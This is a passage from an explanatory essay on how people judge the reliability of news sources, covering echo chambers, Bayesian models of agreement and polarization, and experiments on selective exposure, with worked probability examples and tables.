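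Nguyen's most troubling case is a teenager raised in an echo chamber of this kind. The teenager's family and teachers all belong to it, and a child can't be blamed for trusting them. The teenager looks up new sources and checks whether they are reliable, but judges them by what the family taught. Goldman's advice wouldn't help much, because the people who vouch for experts and report their track records belong to the same group. Nguyen thinks this teenager may be blameless, unlike an adult who joins an echo chamber for comfort, or someone in a bubble who never bothers to look outside it.

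Nguyen says the way out of an echo chamber is to suspend all one's beliefs about whom to trust and start again, giving every source a provisional hearing. Derek Black, whose father raised him to be a leader of American white nationalism, did something like this over several years. It began when a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Few people would do this without a strong reason to think their whole outlook was mistaken, and members of an echo chamber rarely see such a reason.

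Jennifer Lackey, in *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology*, argues that the structure of an echo chamber isn't what is wrong with it. Critics complained that Donald Trump watched only Fox News and similar sources. Lackey thinks the problem was that his source was unreliable, and that relying on a single source isn't a fault in itself. Levy cites Lackey's related point that people who ignore climate sceptics protect themselves from misleading evidence.

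Nguyen's example of the professors of aesthetics is a problem for Lackey's account. Everything the professors say may be true, but someone who listens only to them will miss the most important news in the country. So a source's reliability has to depend on what it leaves out as well as on whether its reports are accurate. Lackey's account also gives the teenager no practical help, because the family's sources look reliable to anyone who grew up trusting them.

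### Setting your own view aside

The philosopher David Christensen defends an independence principle. When the voter judges how far to trust someone's opinion on a question, she should set aside her own reasoning about that question. Suppose an outlet with a good record and no obvious interest in the outcome reports that the wage rise eliminated no jobs. Under this principle, she may not trust the outlet less because of that report alone. Adam Elga defends a similar idea. If she would have said beforehand that she and a friend were equally likely to be right in a disagreement, she should still think so once they disagree.

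The idea is most convincing in simple cases. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Neither can reasonably say, "My answer is right, so you must have made the mistake." If both reasoned this way after ten such disagreements, each would conclude that she was better at arithmetic without ever having checked an answer. Elga calls this bootstrapping.

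The principle conflicts with the argument that agreement is a sign of quality. When the voter was 80 per cent sure of job losses, a report of no losses cut her confidence in an unfamiliar outlet from 50 to 29 per cent. If she first sets aside her reasons for expecting losses and puts their chance at 50 per cent, she would expect both a perfect outlet and a coin-flipping one to report no losses half the time. The report is then no evidence of the outlet's quality, and her confidence in it stays at 50 per cent.

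But a strict ban on using agreement to judge a source goes too far. Suppose a woman who weighs 70 kilograms steps on a bathroom scale and it shows 7. She is right to conclude that the scale is broken, even though her reason is a belief about what the scale is supposed to measure. Lackey gives a similar example. If somebody tells you that two and two don't make four, you should doubt that person's competence or sincerity rather than your own arithmetic.

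Defenders of the principle reply that the woman doesn't need to rely on any disputed reasoning, because she knows that no healthy adult weighs 7 kilograms and that last year's clothes still fit. Before stepping on the scale, she would have agreed that a reading of 7 would mean it was broken. But if it showed 68, she couldn't dismiss the reading just because she expected 70, since she might have lost weight.

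The voter's case is closer to the reading of 68. If an outlet reported that the wage rise had eliminated every job in the region, she could easily see that this was false. But a report of no job losses contradicts only her impression from what she has seen around her, and a careful study might well overturn that. If she owned a business and had watched a dozen similar firms lay people off because of the higher wage, she would have better grounds for doubting the study, though still not certain ones.

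The principle is most useful when the voter's belief came from the same circle as the source she is judging. Suppose she was undecided until outlet A told her that jobs were lost. She thinks A is equally likely to be always right or right only half the time, so she is now 75 per cent sure that jobs were lost. Then outlet B, which she rates the same way, reports no losses.

| How she judges the outlets | Chance that A is the good kind | Chance that B is the good kind |
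|---|---|---|
| By whether they agree with her 75 per cent belief | 60% | 33% |
| By setting that belief aside and comparing the two reports | 33% | 33% |

The second row is correct. Her belief came entirely from A's report, so using it to test A means counting the same report twice. Once B has contradicted A, she has equal reason to doubt both and should be undecided again. She favours A in the first row only because she happened to read it first. If she had started with B, she would favour B. Nguyen's teenager is in a similar position, with a whole upbringing in place of a single report.

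A related mistake is possible even when everyone reached their opinions independently. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses trusted advisers because they believe in it too. Their unanimous support for the diet is then expected and should count for much less. If the voter asks twenty people at random about the wage rise and fifteen agree with her, she has learned something, but she learns nothing more by dropping the five who disagreed and noting that the other fifteen all agree.

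This is a serious difficulty for Begby's account, in which a reader chooses peers because they agree with her and then becomes more confident because they agree. She may learn something from their views on new questions, but she can't count their agreement as evidence on the questions she used to choose them.

Elga makes an exception that helps Begby's case. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about the soul, when a fetus becomes a person and much else. Elga argues that people who disagree this widely have no reason to regard one another as peers, so they aren't obliged to move towards one another's views. But the dispute over the wage rise is much narrower. Both sides agree on what a job is and what payroll records would show, so the voter can set aside her view of the wage rise and still have plenty to judge an outlet by.

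### Looking harder at hostile evidence

People also tend to search for flaws in reports they dislike and let agreeable ones pass. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that this can be reasonable. As Begby explains the argument, evidence that fits what someone already believes has a ready explanation, so she has little reason to look for another, while evidence that doesn't fit still needs one. Scientists likewise check a strange laboratory result more carefully than an expected one. Someone who searches harder for flaws will find more of them, which might be why the students in the death-penalty experiment thought worse of a research method when its result was unwelcome. In the abstract of a later talk, *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias*, Kelly says that his 2008 argument relied on the best psychological account then available.

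It makes sense for the voter to spend her limited effort checking hostile studies, but she has to remember that she didn't check the friendly ones as carefully. Suppose 40 per cent of studies like those she reads have a serious flaw, and she finds the flaw three-quarters of the time when she reads carefully. She reads a hostile study carefully and skims a friendly one. There is a 30 per cent chance that she will find a flaw in the hostile study and rightly dismiss it. If she doesn't find one, the chance that the hostile study is sound rises from 60 per cent to 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 86 per cent. The chance that the friendly study is sound is still 60 per cent, because she never tested it, so she should trust the hostile study more.

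As with any other evidence, a reader who allows for her own habits can't expect extra scrutiny to support her view on average. If she reliably ends up more convinced of her original view, she is probably treating the study that agrees with her as though it had passed checks she never made, or giving the opposing study too little credit for passing them. She would be breaking a principle Kelly himself states, that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe given all of it.

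### Is there a duty to read the other side?

Begby doubts Worsnip's claim that people are obliged to read across political lines. Begby argues that people who follow politics closely already know what the other side will say, and that, given what they believe, it isn't obvious that hearing more of it would do them any good.

The surveys by Frimer and colleagues count against Begby's first reason, because the voters surveyed knew more about their own side's reasons than about the other side's. The second reason assumes that the voter may use her existing beliefs to decide whom to listen to. That is fair if she has her own evidence for those beliefs, but not if she got them from the outlets she would keep reading.

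Meeting Worsnip's obligation also need not take much of the voter's time. In the example based on Sethi and Yildiz's model, reading an outlet twice cuts the variance of the error in what she learns from it by almost half. By reading the other side now and then, she could learn its slant and check its reports on questions that events later settle. She could then judge it without relying on whether it agreed with her. This would be less helpful to someone in one of Nguyen's echo chambers, who has already learned to treat whatever the other side prints as a lie.

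## How reasonable trust can still drive people apart

Suppose the voter starts reading the other side, and a neighbour who doubts that the wage rise cost jobs reads the same outlets. If both are Bayesian and agree on how accurate each outlet is, their views should move closer together. Yet people who see much the same news often stay far apart, and several models show how this can happen even when everyone is reasonable.

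### Why shared evidence should bring people together

An outlet that is right 80 per cent of the time is four times as likely to report job losses when they happened as when they didn't. Anyone who knows this multiplies her odds by four when she reads such a report. The voter goes from 70 to 90 per cent, and the neighbour goes from 30 to 63. A report of no losses takes them down to 37 and 10. Either report moves both people in the same direction and narrows the gap between them from 40 points to 27.

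David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. If two people watch the same endless stream of evidence, and neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, their predictions about the rest of the stream will eventually match. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes this condition as the agents being "not too opinionated". A neighbour who gave job losses a probability of zero would stay at zero, because multiplying zero by four still gives zero.

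QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates the idea with a biased coin. One person expects it to land heads 11 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent. After n flips, the gap between their expectations is 7 ÷ (n + 9), however the coin lands. It starts at 78 percentage points and falls to 10 after 61 flips and to about 1 after 600.

The voter cannot expect either one report or a hundred to move her own beliefs in a known direction, however she chooses them. If she expected to be 80 per cent confident next year, she should be 80 per cent confident now. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

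She can expect other people's beliefs to drift, though. She thinks a report of job losses is more likely than the neighbour does, so she expects one report to move him from 30 to 43 per cent on average. He expects it to move her from 70 to 57. Each expects the other to agree eventually, so if neither does after years of shared news, each has some reason to wonder whether the other is being honest.

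### Disagreement without any mistake

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees that people will agree in their predictions of future reports, but they can still disagree about what the reports mean. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even a tiny doubt about the meaning of evidence can leave two Bayesians in permanent disagreement. They give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but residue in every building in the country would suggest that the detectors were faulty.

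Suppose the voter now thinks the probability of job losses is two-thirds, the neighbour thinks it is one-third, and both read the same huge collection of studies. She is 99 per cent sure that such studies are right about 70 per cent of the time, while he is 99 per cent sure that the figure is about 75 per cent. Each allows a 1 per cent chance that the studies' results have no known relation to the truth.

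Seventy per cent of the studies report job losses. She expected exactly this if jobs were lost, so she becomes practically certain that they were. He expected 75 per cent if jobs were lost and 25 per cent if they weren't. With so many studies, chance can't explain the difference between 70 and 75, so he decides that the studies are worthless as evidence and still puts the probability of job losses at one-third. The gap between their probabilities has doubled, from 33 points to 67. If the share had been 60 per cent, both would have dismissed the studies and the gap would have stayed at 33.

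They now agree that the next study has a 70 per cent chance of reporting job losses, as the theorem requires. Neither has made a mistake. Before reading anything, each was almost sure of learning the truth and almost as sure that the other would not.

This takes an enormous amount of evidence. With only 50 studies, the share reporting losses could easily be six or seven percentage points off by chance, so the neighbour would have no reason to dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the doubts are small enough, people's views come very close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. The result also depends on how likely people think large surprises are. If they think large surprises are as improbable as a normal distribution would make them, the lasting disagreement shrinks toward zero as the doubts get smaller. The argument therefore better explains why a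 huge amount of data might fail to settle a dispute than why people disagree after reading a few articles.

The neighbour in this example didn't change his view. The same news can also move people's views in opposite directions. This can't happen on a single yes-or-no question if they agree about how reliable the news is, but *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) shows that it can happen on two questions at once. In its example, a liberal and a conservative are each unsure which economic policy and which immigration policy is best. Both then learn that either the liberal policy is best on both issues or the conservative one is, but they don't learn which.

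| Which policies are best | Liberal, before | Liberal, after | Conservative, before | Conservative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both issues | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Conservative on both issues | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |

When they learn that the answers go together, the liberal's confidence in the liberal answer rises from 62.5 to 75 per cent on each issue, while the conservative's falls from 37.5 to 25. The news leaves only the all-liberal and all-conservative packages, and each person already favoured one of them. Neither could have expected to become more convinced, because they thought it equally likely that they would learn the answers did not go together, which would have moved both to 50 per cent on each issue.

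For two yes-or-no questions, Danenberg proves that essentially only this kind of news can permanently drive people apart on both. It is less clear that real voters receive such news. They mostly learn that liberal opinions go together and that conservative opinions go together, which is only weak evidence that the correct answers go together.

In the first row of the table, the conservative's probability that the liberal side is right about everything also rose, from 12.5 to 25 per cent. Danenberg proves that Bayesians who see the same evidence can't move apart on every combination of issues as well as on each issue alone, which suggests a way to check whether people are reasoning badly. Polls usually ask about one issue at a time, so a widening gap in them doesn't show that anyone is. Danenberg also cites the philosopher Dorst, who argues that it can be rational for beliefs to diverge even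 in directions people can predict. Accepting this would mean giving up the martingale property, and with it the standard Bayesian model.

### A small lean in one's own reasoning

A small mistake can separate people under more ordinary conditions. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, study readers who have to work out which outlets to trust. Each day there is a new question, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. A reader forms a rough view from her own experience and reasoning, and then sees what an outlet reports. She never finds out the right answer, but over many questions she learns how closely each outlet's reports match her own conclusions. Her reasoning leans slightly to one political side. She knows it is imprecise but thinks it is unbiased, so she takes a closer match as a sign of a more accurate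 outlet.

Let a be the correlation between her conclusions and the truth, and b the correlation between her conclusions and her side's positions. For an outlet's reports, α and β are the corresponding correlations. If neither side is right more often than the other, the correlation she sees between her conclusions and the outlet's reports is

aα + bβ

She assumes that b is zero, so she divides this by a and credits the outlet with an accuracy of

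α + bβ ÷ a

The second term is her error, and it is largest when a is small. Someone who reasons imprecisely expects even a perfect outlet to match her conclusions only weakly, so she has to infer a lot from small differences in agreement, including those caused by her lean.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the first reader's conclusions have a correlation of 0.20 with the truth and 0.15 with her side's positions. The truth then accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in her conclusions, her lean for about 2 per cent and noise for the rest. The second reader has the same lean but reasons better, so the correlation with the truth is 0.60.

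| Outlet | True accuracy (α) | Slant towards her side (β) | Match with first reader | First reader's trust | Second reader's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Her side's | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.165 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Other side's | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.045 | −0.23 | 0.13 |

The first reader trusts her own side's outlet more than the neutral one because it matches her conclusions very slightly better, even though the neutral one is much more accurate. She thinks the other side's outlet is worse than useless, although it is exactly as accurate as her own side's. The second reader also underrates the other side's outlet, but still trusts the neutral one most.

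This makes the first reader much less accurate. Her best estimate on any question is the outlet's report multiplied by her trust in it. If someone who reads nothing has an average squared error of 1, the neutral outlet would reduce hers to 0.36. Her own side's outlet raises it to 1.19, which is worse than reading nothing, though she believes her error is 0.32.

She would need a long time to reach this point. To judge an outlet's accuracy to within 0.1, she has to know how well it matches her conclusions to within 0.02, which takes about 2,500 questions, or seven years at one a day. The difference between the two partisan outlets is much larger and would show up within a few hundred questions. The model therefore explains distrust of the other side's outlets better than it explains why someone would choose her own side's outlet over a neutral one.

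Things get worse if she also keeps track of which positions belong to which side. She will notice that her conclusions tend to favour her own side. Since she has ruled out a lean of her own, she infers that her side is usually right and that the neutral outlet is biased against it. She may also become overconfident. In the illustration, someone with her actual accuracy and no lean could not produce the pattern she sees. To explain it, she has to raise her estimate of her accuracy from 0.20 to at least 0.22.

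Reading every outlet may not bring people closer together. Gentzkow and colleagues compare people who read one outlet with people who read three: a neutral one that is always right, and one slanted towards each side. Those who read all three can weight them to best match their own reasoning. In the next illustration, two readers lean in opposite directions, and both have a correlation of 0.20 with the truth. The slanted outlets have an accuracy of 0.6 and a slant of 0.8. Disagreement runs from 0 to 1.

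| Strength of each reader's lean (b) | Disagreement if each reads one outlet | Disagreement if both read all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

Readers with a very slight lean choose the neutral outlet if they can have only one, so they agree completely. If they read all three, each is swayed slightly by her own side's outlet, and they move apart. Readers with a stronger lean choose their own side's outlet if they can have only one, and reading all three moderates them. In these figures, the benefit of reading all three is much larger than the harm. But readers with the stronger lean still disagree a good deal after reading the same news, because in this model misplaced trust causes selective exposure and remains when selective exposure is removed.

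### Friends who stay silent

A lot of news reaches people through friends, who choose what to pass on. *Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2021) models people who come across honest but imperfect stories about a yes-or-no question. Some share every story they find, and others share only those that support one side. Nobody invents or alters a story, and everyone knows which friends are selective.

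Someone who fully understands this can still learn the truth, because a friend's silence is also evidence. Suppose the wage rise cost no jobs. The voter has ten friends who share only stories of job losses, two who share only stories of no losses, and one who shares everything. She and her friends each find one story, which has a 60 per cent chance of being right. On average, she will see 4.8 stories of job losses and 2.4 of no losses. But if she knows that everyone found a story, she can work out that about six of the ten friends kept quiet because theirs reported no losses. Once she counts all the silences, she has an average of 8.4 stories of no losses and 5.6 of job losses, which favours the truth.

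If the voter ignores the silences, she counts twice as many stories for the wrong answer as for the right one. As this happens day after day, she becomes certain of something false. Bowen and colleagues prove that people learn the truth if the stories are accurate enough. Below some threshold of accuracy, they become certain of whatever most of their selective friends favour. For the voter, that threshold is 75 per cent if she ignores silence completely.

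Having more friends can make this worse. If she had twice as many of each kind, the threshold would rise to about 77 per cent, because the stories she finds for herself would count for less. More accurate news would help, and people could provide it by sharing digests that report only which side most of eleven stories support. If each story is right 60 per cent of the time, a digest would be right just over 75 per cent of the time, which is barely enough with her original number of friends. But across a whole society, a modest improvement in quality can widen divisions for a while, because some people learn the truth while others are still below their threshold.

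Bowen and colleagues stress that a slight misjudgement is enough to drive people apart. In their main simulation, people find a story in 95 per cent of periods, but everyone thinks the figure is 85.5 per cent, so they infer slightly too little when a friend shares nothing. Two people each have 16 friends who share everything and 40 who share selectively. One person's selective friends favour one side by 24 to 16, and the other person's favour the opposite side by the same margin. The two people's beliefs move well apart within 300 periods.

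However, the stories in this simulation carry almost no information. These figures imply a threshold accuracy of about 50.7 per cent, and Bowen and colleagues deliberately made the stories less accurate than that. If these two people ignored silence altogether, the threshold would still be only about 55 per cent. With the voter's more lopsided set of friends, the slight misjudgement gives a threshold of about 53 per cent. So a small mistake about silence misleads people only when the news is little better than a coin toss. News of ordinary quality misleads them only if they have one-sided friends and also seriously fail to notice what those friends leave out.

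Bowen and colleagues also use the model to simulate American opinion on whether the effects of global warming have begun. In 1997, 46 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats thought they had. By 2021, 29 per cent of Republicans and 82 per cent of Democrats thought so. The model can reproduce this divergence, but several other models might too, including one in which people simply follow their party's politicians.

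### When disagreement itself reduces trust

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulate scientists who trust one another less the more they disagree. In each simulation, between 2 and 20 scientists compare two treatments. They all know that the old treatment works half the time, but not whether the new one is better or worse. In fact, it is better. In each round, every scientist chooses the treatment she thinks is better, uses it a fixed number of times, and honestly reports the results to all the others. She discounts a colleague's results more the further apart their beliefs are. In most versions, she completely ignores results from colleagues whose beliefs are too far from hers.

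Suppose one scientist thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the new treatment is better, and another thinks the chance is 30 per cent. The first tries it ten times and it works seven times, which raises her estimate to 88 per cent. If the second fully trusted her result, his estimate would rise to 68 per cent, but because he partly distrusts her, it rises only to 45. They are now 43 points apart instead of 30, so he will trust her next result even less. Because he still thinks the old treatment is better, he never tries the new one. Once he stops listening to those who do, he gets no more evidence about it and, like Suen's readers, can stay wrong indefinitely.

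When scientists did not discount one another's results, every simulation ended in agreement, usually on the right answer. Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the simulations ended in lasting division, 40 per cent in agreement on the truth and 10 per cent in agreement on a falsehood. These shares depend on the settings chosen, and a group counted as divided even if only one scientist held out. When scientists discounted one another's results but never ignored them completely, they always agreed in the end, though it took two or three times as long. Lasting division therefore comes from ignoring others' results completely. Martinez and Tenev found that filtering can reduce disagreement, but their readers hear only one report, so disagreement cannot lead to further disagreement.

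O'Connor and Weatherall call the discounting reasonable without claiming that it is strictly rational. In their simulations it is always a mistake, because all the scientists are honest and equally competent, but elsewhere it often isn't. They describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which one biased researcher keeps producing misleading results, and the others do better if they can learn to discount those results. Their real-world example is the dispute over whether Lyme disease persists after a short course of antibiotics. Most doctors think it doesn't and regard colleagues who treat "chronic Lyme" as quacks, while these colleagues think their critics serve the interests of industry. Each side has access to the other's evidence but gives it little weight.

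Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, simulate much larger groups. In one version, 1,000 people each estimate a quantity from five noisy readings and then exchange estimates. Each person fully trusts anyone whose estimate is within a certain range of her own and ignores everyone else. The range narrows as she becomes more confident. Overall, estimates moved towards the truth, but some people became completely confident of a wrong value. This was more common in larger networks, where even someone with an extreme view could find others who shared it.

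Madsen and colleagues then tried two remedies. Making a fifth of the population seek out people who disagreed with them reduced the uniformity of people's contacts by only about 2 per cent. Announcing the truth to everyone at intervals worked better, but mainly near the start, before people had become sure of their beliefs.

The people in the simulation are probably not rational, although the paper's title calls them that. They are all honest and drew the same number of readings from the same source, so none of them has a good reason to ignore estimates far from their own. They also treat every exchange as new evidence, even though after a few rounds their friends' estimates already include their own. The simulation is therefore better evidence about people who count the same opinion many times than about people who reason well.

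### Could she notice the mistake?

If the voter and her neighbour disagree about what it means that 70 per cent of studies report job losses, neither has made a mistake in reasoning, so neither will find one by checking. The same is true of Danenberg's liberal and conservative. In the other models, people fail to account for silence, distrust honest colleagues or overlook their own bias, and some of these mistakes are easier to notice than others.

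Neglect of silence should be the easiest mistake to notice. In Bowen and colleagues' simulation, each person knows that 16 friends share everything they find. Over ten periods, she expects about 137 stories from them and receives about 152. If she kept count, she would soon realise that her friends find more news than she thought, and that the silent ones must be holding something back. The simulated people can't learn this because Bowen and colleagues assume that they never question their estimate of how much news their friends find. An experiment by Enke, which Bowen and colleagues describe, gives some support for that assumption. Participants knew exactly how their information had been selected, and reminding them of it reduced their neglect but did not remove it.

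A sceptical scientist could correct misplaced distrust by trying the new treatment, but a voter can't run her own experiment on the minimum wage. In cases like hers, O'Connor and Weatherall's suggestion about Lyme disease may be more useful. They propose that a neutral group review the evidence, since people who distrust the other side may listen to someone whose views are closer to their own.

Bias is hardest to notice in one's own reasoning. Gentzkow and colleagues cite research showing that people underestimate their own biases, and in their model more reading doesn't help, because the reader's mistaken beliefs about herself and the outlets fit everything she reads. At first, she might notice that the news keeps moving her towards her own side, which a Bayesian shouldn't expect. Once she has concluded that her side is usually right, she starts each new question leaning that way, and the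 news no longer surprises her. She also can't simply stop trusting her own reasoning. Gentzkow and colleagues show that someone with no trusted standard could never tell an accurate outlet from one that is always wrong.

If some of the questions were later settled, she could discover that she is less accurate than she thinks. In the illustration, her average squared error is nearly four times what she believes, and about twenty settled questions would usually reveal this. They would have to be questions whose answers she accepts no matter who reports them, such as next month's unemployment figure or the result of a football match. A court ruling on election fraud might not work, because if she already distrusts the court, she may take a ruling against her side as further proof that the court is biased.

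## Do people seek accuracy or comfort?

To find out whether people like the voter choose agreeable sources for comfort or for accuracy, experimenters can vary how much people can read and how much they know about source quality. They can also pay people for correct answers, or use a topic that nobody cares about. The rival accounts predict different results:

| What the experimenter does | Reader who wants comfort | Truth-seeker who knows source quality but can read little | Truth-seeker who is unsure of source quality |
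|---|---|---|---|
| Lets people read less | No more selective | More selective | More selective |
| States how accurate each source is | Still selective | Weighs stated accuracy against her own confidence | Stops using agreement as a guide |
| Pays for correct answers | Less selective | Little change | Little change |
| Uses a topic nobody cares about | Not selective | Still selective | Still selective |

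Payment is the weakest of these tests, because nobody knows how much money would outweigh people's preference for agreement. In the studies that Hart and colleagues pooled, people were about as selective when a topic had real consequences for them as when it had none. People may already have been trying to be accurate, or the consequences may have been too small to matter.

Other people may want the right answer but be bad at choosing sources. They would make the same mistake on a dull topic, even with money at stake and the facts about each source in front of them.

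### When people can read less

In most early experiments, participants could read as many items as they liked. Fischer, Jonas and colleagues (2005), in *Selective exposure to information: the impact of information limits*, ran four experiments on the effect of restricting that choice. In the first, limiting the number of items made participants favour supporting items more strongly. A truth-seeker with limited attention might do the same. Smith and colleagues' experiment on time pressure had a similar result.

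The second experiment had no cap, only a cue that information was scarce, and the cue had the same effect. So someone who believes that information is scarce may choose just as carefully as someone who faces an actual limit.

The last two experiments looked for the reason. People picked the items they expected to be best, and they expected supporting items to be better than opposing ones. This expectation affected their choices more when there was a limit.

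In a made-up example, a voter sees ten headlines, five from each side, and rates how good she expects each article to be, out of ten. She gives her own side's articles 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the other side's 7.5, 6.5, 5.5, 4.5 and 3.5. If she reads all ten, half are from her own side. If she has time for only the four with the highest ratings, three are from her own side, and if she has time for only two, both are. Her opinion of the other side's articles is the same in each case.

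The direct version of the comfort account therefore looks wrong, since a simple taste for agreement doesn't explain why a cap should strengthen it. But the experiments don't show why people rate the other side's articles lower. People might have good reasons to, or they might find it comforting to think that their opponents write bad articles.

In *Selective exposure and information quantity*, Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) varied the number of items offered to participants who had already made a decision. The number offered is different from the number people can read. Participants preferred items that supported their decision when offered ten, but strongly preferred the opposing item when offered only two.

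In further studies, Fischer and colleagues ruled out dissonance and the greater difficulty of processing ten items as explanations for the difference. They traced the difference to what people notice when they choose. With two items, the obvious contrast is which side each one takes, and people choose the opposing one. With more than two, they start comparing the items for expected quality and choose the supporting ones.

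A simple wish for comfort doesn't easily explain this, because someone who dislikes disagreement could have taken the agreeable item. The two-expert model, which favours the like-minded of two equally reliable sources, doesn't predict it either. The participants seem to have thought that checking a decision means looking at the case against it.

### Discomfort or disbelief

Researchers have often attributed selective exposure to cognitive dissonance without measuring whether opposing news makes people uncomfortable. Metzger, Hartsell and Flanagin (2015), in *Cognitive Dissonance or Credibility?*, measured this discomfort in an online experiment with 2,146 American adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of one story from Fox News, NPR, CNN or one of three political blogs. The story was about either same-sex marriage or funding for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. Participants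 then rated how they had felt while reading, how credible the source was and how likely they would be to choose it again.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Opposing source | Balanced source | Like-minded source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | 2.92 | 2.58 | 2.36 |
| Credibility of the source | 2.31 | 3.14 | 3.05 |
| Likelihood of choosing it again | 1.70 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Opposing sources produced the most dissonance, as Festinger's theory predicts, but even there the average was below the midpoint of the scale. Some items also counted ordinary disagreement as dissonance, such as whether participants had agreed with the article's stance and whether they liked the source. These items would have raised the average for opposing stories, and it was still low, so few people can have felt much distress.

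Metzger and colleagues think credibility explains people's choice of sources better than avoiding discomfort does. Balanced sources caused more dissonance than like-minded ones, yet participants were not significantly less willing to return to them. If participants had been avoiding discomfort, they should have preferred the like-minded sources. They also found the two kinds of source about equally credible, so someone who wanted credible news would be happy with either.

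The numbers support this less firmly than they seem to. Credibility was slightly higher for balanced sources, but average willingness to return was slightly higher for like-minded ones, as dissonance theory predicts. The gap in willingness was 0.18, which falls just short of significance given standard errors of 0.07 on both averages.

A more serious problem is that Metzger and colleagues dropped everyone who misjudged the slant of the source they saw. For a balanced source, this left only people who placed it at the exact midpoint between liberal and conservative, so a Republican who thought CNN was liberal was excluded. The comparison of dissonance rests on about 690 people. The result shows only that partisans trust a source they agree is balanced. Most arguments about news start over sources that some people call balanced and others don't, and the analysis left out the people who disagreed.

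Participants also could not choose what they saw, and they only predicted what they would choose later. Some may have said they would return to a balanced source because it sounded like the right answer. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that using a source might lead people to trust it, rather than the reverse.

### Coloured balls

People aren't emotionally attached to their beliefs about the colour of a ball in an urn, so if they still choose like-minded sources when guessing it, they are unlikely to be doing so for comfort. If they also know how accurate each source is, doubt about quality can't explain the choice either.

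Montanari and Nunnari ran an experiment of this kind in 2017 with 201 Americans recruited online. In each round, participants guessed the colour of one of ten balls in an urn. They earned a dollar if their guess was correct in one randomly chosen round. Before each guess they consulted either a blue or a red expert, who behaved as in the two-expert model. Participants knew both error rates.

| Prior for blue | Red expert's error rate | Blue expert's error rate | Better choice | Decisions to ask a blue expert |
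|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 50% | Blue | 66% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | Blue | 70% |
| 60% | 30% | 70% | Red | 24% |
| 80% | 30% | 70% | Blue | 24% |

When the experts were equally reliable, most participants chose the one who leaned towards their prior, as a truth-seeker should. When the opposing expert was more reliable, participants chose that expert in about three-quarters of decisions, which was right only when their prior was weak.

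The strength of the prior made no detectable difference to whom participants asked. They seem to have followed a simpler rule of picking the more reliable expert and leaning towards their own side only when the two were otherwise equal. With an 80 per cent prior for blue, anyone who asked a red expert and followed the advice would be right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for ignoring the expert and guessing blue. Participants in that group did worse than if they had followed their priors.

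The drop from about 70 to 24 per cent matters most for the larger question, because it shows that people readily gave up the like-minded expert once they knew the other was better. If anything, they did so too easily. The people who read political material in Westerwick and colleagues' study were less willing to switch, perhaps because they cared more about agreement or didn't believe the source labels.

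### Good intentions and bad rules

In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) tested whether people can recognise when a like-minded source is the right one. In a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, 344 participants guessed whether a ball was green or orange, knowing that one colour had a probability of 70, 75 or 80 per cent. Before guessing, they saw exactly how often each of two computerised advisers would give each answer, then chose one adviser. A right guess could earn them $10.

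In six of the problems, the advisers sometimes made false reports, as the experts in the two-expert model do. In another six, they sometimes said nothing but never said anything false. In these, a green-leaning adviser revealed the ball's colour 70 per cent of the time when it was green and 30 per cent when it was orange. An orange-leaning adviser did the reverse.

For someone who is 70 per cent sure that the ball is green, the chances of a right guess are:

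| How the advisers are biased | Asking the green-leaning adviser | Asking the orange-leaning adviser |
|---|---|---|
| They sometimes make false reports | 91% | 79% |
| They sometimes stay silent | 79% | 91% |

The best choice of adviser reverses when advisers can stay silent. If she hears nothing from the orange-leaning adviser, she will guess green and usually be right. She needs someone who will speak up when the ball is orange, and the orange-leaning adviser does so 70 per cent of the time.

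Participants chose the better adviser in 64 per cent of the problems with false reports and 52 per cent of those with silence, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In two control problems, where both advisers leaned the same way and one was plainly more accurate, they chose the better adviser 89 per cent of the time, so most participants understood the task and were trying.

Their mistakes were not random. Charness and colleagues could match 70 per cent of participants to one of four rules, allowing each person at most two departures in 12 choices:

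| Rule | Share of the participants who fitted a rule |
|---|---|
| Choose the better adviser | 35% |
| Always choose the adviser who leans towards your prior | 35% |
| Always choose the adviser who leans against it | 17% |
| Choose the adviser most likely to settle the matter | 13% |

Only about a quarter of all participants consistently chose well, and just as many always sought confirmation. Those who chose well got 91 per cent of the available improvement in accuracy. Those who always sought confirmation or always sought contradiction got less than half.

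Comfort can't explain why some participants sought confirmation, because the favoured colour kept changing and nobody had a reason to care about it. Participants also knew the advisers' error rates. Charness and colleagues asked them to write advice for future participants, with a bonus for the most useful. Those who sought confirmation often gave a considered defence of their rule, arguing that an adviser should be most accurate about the colour most likely to come up.

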